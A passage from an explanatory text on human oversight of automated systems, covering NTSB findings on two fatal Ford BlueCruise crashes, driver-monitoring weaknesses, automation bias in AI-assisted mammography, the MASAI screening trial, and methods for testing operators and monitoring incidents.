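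The threshold can also stop working as intended when the model is used at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in the British health service, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the data differed from earlier data. Small changes in specificity matter when cancers are rare. If specificity at the high threshold fell from 98% to 96%, false alerts would double to about 398 and precision would drop from 19% to 11%. The hospital could detect this within days by counting alerts, long before it knew which patients had cancer.

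## Keeping the operator able to supervise

Even a well-chosen alert helps only if the operator is ready to act on it. A partially automated car may give no alert, because the driver's job includes catching hazards that the car has failed to detect. The driver must therefore watch the road for hours when nothing goes wrong, then respond correctly within a second or two.

### Why watching a reliable system is hard

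People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

People miss more hazards when hazards are rare, even before they have had time to tire. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes two experiments in which people saw brief clips of road scenes. When half the scenes contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to spot 80% of them, and older viewers just under half a second. When only 1% of scenes contained one, viewers missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. The 1% rate is much closer to how often drivers encounter a stopped car in the middle of a motorway at night.

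Reliance also grows as people use a system without seeing it fail. If a system fails to handle a hazard once in 50,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it has a 79% chance of seeing no failure in the first year. If it failed once in 5,000 miles, that chance would be only 9%. Most owners of the better system will therefore judge it having seen no failures. If they watch less carefully as a result, the safety improvement can disappear. For example, if drivers miss one failure in 50 with the worse system and one in five with the better one, they will crash once in 250,000 miles with either.

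Those figures are invented, but the change in behaviour is real. The NTSB cites several studies on public roads in which drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, when partial automation was on. The system's design also matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, surveyed owners of systems from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the system.

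### What takeover experiments found

A driver who looks back at the road has to work out what is ahead, whether it is moving, and whether the car is already dealing with it. Horrey and Wickens measured how looking away affects drivers' responses in a simulator study of ordinary driving, summarised by the NTSB. A hazard appeared about two and a half seconds from collision, just after the driver looked up from a task inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often. At 75 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in that extra half second.

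Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. People react faster in an emergency, so these times don't show how quickly a driver can brake. Regaining steady control can take longer than taking over. In another simulator study, by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering was steady again.

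Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour, after which it drove towards a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent these crashes, apparently because many drivers expected the car to respond. Checking where drivers are looking is therefore not enough to establish that they are ready to act.

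### How BlueCruise checks the driver

Ford's BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, with automatic steering. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E it had two modes.

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Most roads with clear lane markings | Motorways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail |
| How the car checks the driver | Force on the steering wheel, and a camera | Camera only |
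| Maximum speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

The camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

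Checking the driver's eyes is better than checking only the steering wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's partial automation detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on. But BlueCruise's five-second timer reset whenever the camera registered a look at the road, even one that lasted only 0.2 seconds. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

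### San Antonio: five seconds that counted as attentive

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already seen it and changed lanes.

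The Ford driver was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. The NTSB recovered the record of where he looked. The distances below assume a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 | Screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
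| 1.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. But his longest glance at it lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the time needed to trigger a warning, and the timer reset each time he looked up. The system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

A driver at that speed who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 130 metres to stop. He was looking at the screen when he came within that distance of the crash site. Braking or swerving later could still have made the crash less severe, but his next two looks at the road each lasted less than half a second.

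Shortening the timer would not have produced a warning in those five seconds. Each glance was short enough to pass a three-second limit, and even the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car screens. The problem was the pattern of repeated glances, which a timer cannot detect if it restarts at every glance.

The driver had also received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He heard a chime at the second warning but soon went back to the screen. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is probably a little high, because most of the glance that set off the first warning must have come before those 30 seconds began.

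### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Hyundai's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both drivers died. The Mach-E's camera system had, with high confidence, recorded its driver as looking at the road for the entire five seconds before the crash.

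A picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open. At the edge of the frame, her left hand is holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone.

Investigators tested whether the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road by putting a man in the same position in a parked Mach-E. When he looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel, the system correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments. When he held a phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the system classified his gaze as on the windscreen.

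The camera faces the driver, so it can estimate which way the eyes are pointing but can't see what is between the steering wheel and the windscreen. A phone held upright stands higher than the wheel. The driver's line of sight to it presumably continues to the windscreen, the only area the system counts as the road.

This shows that she could have used a phone without getting a warning, but it doesn't show that she did. Investigators could not examine her phone, and its records show no call or text at the time of the crash. She had also been drinking, so she might have failed to react even if she was looking at the road.

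### Why the car did not slow down

Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for stationary vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. Both cars were above that speed.

Ford made this choice because radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but can mistake a sign, bridge or overpass for a stopped car, especially at the long distances that matter at high speed. Suppose a car passes 20,000 such structures for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and mistakes one in 2,000 of them for a vehicle. It would brake unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle in its lane, risking being hit from behind each time.

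The car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that was switched on in both crashes. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the car registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. The confidence of that detection was 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5.

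The case for avoiding false braking is reasonable on its own, but Ford also let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped vehicle. People watching a reliable system tend to miss rare events like this. An assumption register would list "the driver notices a stationary vehicle at 80 mph and brakes in time", and Ford would have needed evidence for it from drivers who had used the system for months.

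The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. It warned that adaptive cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, and that emergency braking might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night. But it also stated that emergency braking could detect moving or stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, so a careful reader could have concluded that the car would probably stop.

A better manual might not have prevented either crash. The NTSB concludes that neither driver lacked familiarity with the system. That is plausible for the San Antonio driver, who had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, but the investigators never established how well the Philadelphia driver knew it. Even drivers who know about a limitation may stop watching for it after months without a problem.

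### Good ratings from slower tests

The 2022 Mach-E did well in consumer tests of collision warning and automatic braking, but those tests used much lower speeds when the obstacle was a stopped car.

| | Highest speed towards a stopped car |
|---|---|
| US government rating, automatic braking | 25 mph |
| IIHS, automatic braking | 25 mph |
| US government rating, collision warning | 45 mph |
| Euro NCAP, warning and braking | 50 mph |
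| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

A car has nine times as much kinetic energy at 75 mph as at 25 mph, so a good result in the slower test is weak evidence of how it will perform at the higher speed. Consumer Reports and the IIHS also rated BlueCruise favourably against other partial automation systems, but that did not make it safe enough.

Tests are starting to cover higher speeds. The IIHS raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, now tests whether adaptive cruise control slows for a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 81 mph. A new US safety standard will require automatic braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness, and to activate at up to 90 mph. Most new cars must comply from September 2029.

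The NTSB calculated that in a crash like the one in San Antonio, a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

### Alcohol, speed and Ford's response

According to Noble's *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, Ford says that the investigation found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor. The company promised to seriously consider the board's recommendations.

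Alcohol was a factor in Philadelphia. The NTSB estimates the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and tests also found cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and according to Newsday the case had no trial date as of late March 2026. In San Antonio, however, police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver had been drinking, which may explain why the Honda had stopped.

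Speed also mattered more in Philadelphia. The Ford crashed while going 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. At 45 mph, the driver could have seen the Hyundai for almost eight seconds instead of five, and the car would have been within the speed range where its braking had tested well. Ford offered a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but BlueCruise worked without it. Drivers could also set that version to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone.

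Ford is probably right about defects, but that does not settle whether the design was safe. The gaze timer reset as designed, and the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles as designed. Ford has since changed part of the design, and Noble reports that version 1.4 and later work only with automatic braking on. Neither driver had switched it off, so that change would not have helped here. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, thinks both crashes would still have happened with the updated version, and Shepardson's report for Reuters quotes no one who disagrees.

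### Comparing the remedies

The table gives rough judgements of what each proposed remedy would have changed in the two crashes. They are rough because the cars recorded little about what the drivers did earlier in their trips.

| Remedy | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Add up short glances | Possibly a warning before the last five seconds | No effect while the phone counted as the road |
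| Warn after three seconds, using sound at once | Earlier warnings before the last glances, none during them | An earlier warning about half a minute before impact |
| Detect a phone in the hand | No effect | Possibly a warning while she held it |
| Limit hands-free driving to 65 mph | Cruise control could have slowed, if the sensors had detected the Honda | Slower impact and more time to react |
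| Turn off hands-free mode in work zones | No effect | Driver would have had to hold the wheel |
| Lock the driver out after repeated warnings | Depends on how many warnings it took | Unlikely, with one warning recorded |

**Adding up glances.** Euro NCAP's top ratings require a driver-monitoring system that warns drivers when they have looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The count restarts only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. This addresses the weakness in Ford's timer. If the rule had applied in San Antonio, the total would have reached 10 seconds by the time of the second warning, unless the driver had watched the road for two seconds in between. In that case, the count would have restarted and might not have reached 10 before impact. Nobody can show that the rule would have prevented the crash.

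**Earlier warnings.** Euro NCAP also requires a warning after three seconds of looking away, compared with Ford's five. At 75 mph, a car travels 67 metres in those two extra seconds. A driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to notice a sound or vibration than a message behind the steering wheel. But drivers may learn to glance up just long enough to stop the warnings. In one study that the NTSB cites, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel got a first reminder every 3.2 miles on average, so they had not learned from the reminders to keep their hands there.

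Euro NCAP's requirements cover a phone held against the upper part of the steering wheel, and the IIHS checks whether a system detects that the driver is holding a phone-sized object. A carmaker may need a second camera, mounted higher in the car, to pass reliably. A team can repeat the NTSB's experiment in an afternoon, using phones of several sizes and drivers of different heights.

Limits on speed and road type are easier to verify because they do not depend on judging the driver's attention. Ford already restricted hands-free driving to approved motorways, and the NTSB praised this. But when approving roads, Ford disregarded work zones unless they closed lanes or narrowed them too much, and its map still showed a limit of 55 mph where the signs showed 45. The hands-required mode had few road restrictions and worked at up to 113 mph, far beyond what automatic braking can handle. The NTSB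 wants federal guidelines to tie the maximum speed to what the whole system can do.

**Lockout** keeps the automation off after the driver has ignored its warnings too often. The IIHS expects lockout to last for the rest of the drive when a driver fails to respond to a series of warnings. UN Regulation 171, which covers the approval of driver assistance in Europe and many other countries, requires the system to stay off until the car is next started if the driver is disengaged repeatedly or for too long. Its first warning to look at the road may come as late as five seconds after the driver looks away, the same as Ford's. Lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention on every trip, but it has to begin safely because it hands control to a distracted driver. Neither Ford driver is known to have ignored a warning for long, so a rule that counts only ignored warnings would probably not have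 locked either of them out.

Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Some systems share the steering with the driver and keep the car less precisely centered in its lane. The NTSB cites research in which this improved drivers' engagement, partly because they could feel that the car was imperfect. The approach works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so a carmaker that uses it can't offer hands-free driving.

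That may sacrifice less safety than it seems to. The IIHS found that cars with partial automation had no lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The cars were Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. Until someone shows that they do, a carmaker can't cite safety benefits from partial automation to justify the risk of distracted drivers.

The most defensible first design would probably cap hands-free speed at what the braking can handle and add up glances. The speed cap still protects a driver the camera has misjudged, and the glance count catches the behaviour seen in San Antonio. Neither would make a drunk driver safe. The NTSB has separately asked for alcohol detection in all new cars, and NHTSA has missed a 2024 deadline from Congress to require it.

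### The Tesla recall and open investigations

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot, its partial-automation system. A software update made the warnings more prominent and locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after further crashes in updated cars. A recall can change a driver-monitoring system across a whole fleet within weeks, but someone still has to measure whether it changes how drivers behave.

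The US still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances, recognise a phone in the line of sight and warn earlier, and has asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can order recalls, and Shepardson reports that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations open at the end of March 2026. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

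NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires an attentive driver. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), one investigation covers 3.2 million cars and examines whether the system fails to detect problems or warn the driver when visibility is poor. NHTSA escalated that investigation in March 2026. Another, which began in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations and crashes.

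In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, in poor visibility, and with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera. An assessor could ask the same questions of any carmaker whose safety argument depends on a camera.

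## Testing the model and its users together, before and after release

A carmaker can check in an afternoon whether its camera works through sunglasses, but it has to follow drivers for months to find out whether they still watch the road when using the system. Teams therefore gather evidence in stages, from quick tests that catch obvious faults to records of real use.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
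|---|---|---|
| Standalone model test | How often the model errs on stored cases | What anyone does with its outputs |
| Comprehension test | Whether users understand a display, label or sound | Whether they notice it and act on it when busy |
| Simulator or reader study | How right and wrong outputs change decisions, even in situations too dangerous to create for real | How often those situations occur, or how people behave after months of use |
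| Supervised use, with someone checking the results | Faults in installation and workflow, and the real number of alerts | Rare harms, or what users do when nobody is checking |
| Randomized trial | Whether the whole arrangement changes outcomes | Which part of it made the difference, or whether a different arrangement would work |
| Monitoring after release | Rare events, and changes over time | Rates of harm, unless it also counts uses and catches most events |

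The cheapest tests with people are easy to skip. Five US incident reports describe people who had heart attacks while a consumer heart monitor showed "normal sinus rhythm". The device could detect some irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as its labelling explained. At least one person put off seeking help because of the result. A standalone test would not have revealed the problem, because a heart can keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack. Showing the screen to 20 members of the public and asking them "Could this person be having a heart attack?" would probably have revealed it.

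### How a reader study works

A reader study can measure the two reader terms in the joint error rate, which are how often readers miss what the model misses and how often they dismiss its correct flags. The usual design is called multi-reader, multi-case, and it works like this:

1. The team collects cases whose true answers it knows from biopsies or years of follow-up.
2. Several clinicians each read every case. Half of them start with the AI's output and half without.
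3. After at least a month, when they have probably forgotten the cases, they read them all again the other way.
4. Analysts compare each reader's results with and without the output.

Differences in reader skill and case difficulty largely cancel out, because the same people read the same cases with and without the AI. Having half the readers start with the AI and the other half start without it keeps the effect of practice from looking like a benefit of the AI.

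RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. That makes 1,800 readings in each condition, but not 1,800 independent pieces of evidence. The uncertainty in the AI's average effect is roughly

variance = V(readers) ÷ R + V(cases) ÷ C + V(rest) ÷ (R × C)

where R is the number of readers, C is the number of cases, and each V measures how much the effect varies from that source. Suppose the effect on sensitivity varies between readers with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 12 readers, the standard error of the average is at least 2.3 points, however many cases they read. Three readers with four times as many cases would produce the same number of readings, but the standard error would be at least 4.6 points.

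An assessor also has to check which result improved. In the study that RSNA describes, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the AI, but there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity or specificity. This can happen when the accuracy measure uses the readers' full range of suspicion scores, while sensitivity and specificity count only their final decisions, which are what affect patients. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast imaging, gives an example in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time.

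### Why some of the outputs must be wrong

Averages like these can hide what happens when the model errs. If a model misses 10% of cancers, a test set with 75 cancers will contain only seven or eight misses. That is too few to measure how readers respond to them, so the team has to add wrong outputs deliberately.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how 27 radiologists used suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and each mammogram came with a suggested category. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

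| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

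The figures do not show how often this happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without one. A wrong category doesn't always change the patient's care. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both normally lead back to routine screening.

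*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents chose a category and a plan for what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the residents chose the right category, they followed the AI to the wrong plan 19.4% of the time. A study that scored only the category would have counted those cases as successes, so the test should also record the action.

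*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real errors from a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on about 6% fewer points per second when they read those cancers with the AI (0.44 against 0.47). Such a small change is unlikely to explain most of the 32-point fall. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and decided against recalling the patient, as some did in the older British studies.

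The readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy patients it had wrongly flagged, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The score beside each mark may have helped. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case in which the AI marked three spots but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without the AI, and only two did with it. Or the readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity. The study can't rule this out because every reader started without the AI.

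A team can also alter some of a real model's outputs. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that secretly moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. Altering outputs lets the team choose the size of the error, but the errors may fall on easy cases that the real model would get right. Using the product's own mistakes avoids this problem and is usually better once there are enough of them.

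Experience may protect readers better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without the marks. But the study had only nine readers, too few to show that experts are immune.

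### Good results from a trial of 106,000 women

These experiments seem hard to reconcile with the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

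The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The cancer detection rates come from an earlier analysis cited in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

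| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the evidence. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed, as intended, that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI lowered the rate.

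The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of screening with AI. It found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but there were only about two fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm.

Even so, one radiologist with AI, and two for the riskiest examinations, did at least about as well as two radiologists for every examination. This is compatible with strong automation bias because the laboratory studies concentrate on cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on cancers the AI misses, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. In the test set, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. At that rate, the same behaviour reduces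 overall sensitivity by 11 points, and readers would need to gain 17 points on the remaining cancers to break even.

The two kinds of study also tested different outputs. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a finished rating, while the radiologists in MASAI saw marks and a risk score. MASAI also sent the riskiest examinations to two readers, so its results combine the effect of that change with the effect of the marks.

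Automation bias may therefore have occurred in MASAI too. A radiologist might have recalled some of the 82 interval cancers if the AI had not given them a low score, but we can't tell how many from the overall rates. A hospital that relies on the trial should still track the cancers its own AI misses, because the balance could change if the AI began to miss more.

The result is also specific to the arrangement that the researchers tested. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which it supported a single reader. The pooled estimate is a 13% higher detection rate with AI, but the review advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

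### How many successes are enough

A trial of 106,000 women is out of reach for most teams, and no one can run one for a failure that would kill people. A team that wants to show that operators respond correctly to a rare failure usually relies on a simulator. If every participant succeeds, a simple formula gives the number it needs:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(required success rate)

If the true success rate were only R, the chance of n successes in a row would be Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials to bring that chance below 5%.

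| Success rate to demonstrate | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

For high success rates, the number of participants needed is about 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate. A carmaker that claims 90% of drivers would avoid harm needs 29 drivers, and one that claims 99% needs 299.

The formula is valid only if the team follows its rules. A single failure raises the number of trials required for 99% from 299 to 473. If the team changes the design after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier successes belong to a different product. The trials must also be independent. Ten pilots who each succeed 30 times have not provided 300 independent successes, since a pilot who understands the alert the first time will probably understand it every time.

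Small tests are useful for finding problems. If a label confuses 30% of crews, there is an 83% chance that it will confuse at least one of five. But five crews without a failure only support a success rate of at least 55%, and a problem that affects one crew in 20 would probably not appear.

### Who should take part

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) recommends three to five crews for certification tests of this kind, and more than three for designs that are new, complex or highly integrated. By the formula, three to five crews are enough to look for design faults but far too few to confirm an assumption about how reliably pilots respond. The guidance is voluntary and came from the industry's review of the 737 MAX accidents.

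Its advice on choosing participants applies well beyond aviation:

- Early in development, test pilots come first, because they can spot faults in an unfinished design. For certification the order reverses, with airline and other working pilots first and development test pilots last.
- The group should include pilots close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft as well as some with more than 3,000 hours.
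- Where practical, pilots should come from at least two or three different regions, cultures or language backgrounds. This matters for a test of labels, for example, but not for a test of whether pilots can reach a switch.
- Nobody who helped to develop the design or write the test should take part as a subject.

For a radiology tool, the equivalent would be to test the tool with newly qualified radiologists as well as the experts who advised the developer. Dratsch and colleagues' results, broken down by experience, show how much a test with experts alone could miss.

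GAMA wants test participants to have enough training that the team can rule out poor training as the cause of an error. It also warns against dwelling on one failure alert during training, because pilots would then expect that failure in the test. People who finished a course last week may also do better than those who took it a year ago. An assessor should ask how long after training the test took place, and whether customers will get the same training.

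GAMA also allows a "confederate", a pilot who knows the script and flies with each participant. This makes the test easier to repeat, but it can't show how two pilots who don't know the script would divide the work, and the division of work was a weakness on flight 447.

### When faults are too common

Even representative users behave differently in a test where problems are more common than in their normal work. People miss more road hazards when hazards are rare, and Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the same is true of disease. Half the patients in a reader study may have cancer, which gives readers good reason to keep searching, so they may find cancers they would miss at work. Adjusting the results for the mix of cases doesn't correct this, because the mix also changes how readers behave.

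The same thing can happen in the clinic if software sorts patients by risk. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a batch of examinations with an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold for recall without the radiologist noticing. A study in which the readers know an examination's risk group therefore can't replace one in which they don't.

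If the AI makes frequent errors during a test, the study may underestimate how much users rely on it at work, because those who notice several mistakes in an hour may stop trusting it. In a driving simulator, a single failure can have this effect. A driver whose car has just failed to brake for a stopped lorry will watch closely for another failure.

The cleanest solution is to give each participant a long uneventful session and then a single failure. But each person provides only one trial, so showing a 99% success rate takes 299 people. A reasonable compromise is to give each participant several failures, analyse the first separately, and use the later ones only to compare designs. A hospital can also add old cases with known cancers to the daily reading list, provided that the software identifies them before any report goes out.

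### What incident reports can and can't show

The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Researchers analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices with machine learning, and judged whether each event came mainly from the device or from how someone used it. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of the reports described actual harm.

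| Main problem | Reports | Reports of harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |

Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). But this ratio doesn't measure relative risk, because manufacturers have to report a malfunction that could cause harm even if it caused none, while a user's mistake may attract attention only after someone is hurt. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about mechanical faults. Device problems harmed more people in total.

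Calling an incident a "use problem" can hide a fault in the interface. In one report, someone planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop screen moved the treatment target with an accidental click. The review missed the change, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The researchers classed this as a problem with the user's input, but a confirmation prompt for moving the target might have prevented it.

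More recent figures point in a similar direction. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The recalls covered 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%) and 3.6% of the rest. After adjustment for other factors, usage problems were associated with about three times the risk of recall, though plausible values range from just under 1 to almost 11 times. The association doesn't show that the usage problems caused the recalls.

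Incident databases miss many problems. Ren and colleagues found no matching incident report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), 34.5% of 429 reports had too little information to judge whether AI had played a part. Cohen (2025) concludes from a study of about 950 devices that the existing system can't properly assess their safety.

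A report is also unlikely when nobody notices the error. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the device has worked as designed and the cancer may not appear for two years. A hospital can find such errors later if it has kept the AI's output and the radiologist's first reading.

### How Ford learned of the two crashes

Ford's systems did not alert it to either of the fatal BlueCruise crashes, even though connected cars should be easier to monitor. The NTSB reports that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, and only because a state police officer asked the NTSB about BlueCruise and the NTSB then contacted Ford.

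Both cars sent driving data to Ford through programmes that the company had designed to evaluate BlueCruise, not to detect crashes. The data did not include whether the airbags had deployed. The car in Philadelphia also placed an automatic emergency call, which included the airbag data but not whether BlueCruise was on.

The records inside the cars had gaps as well:

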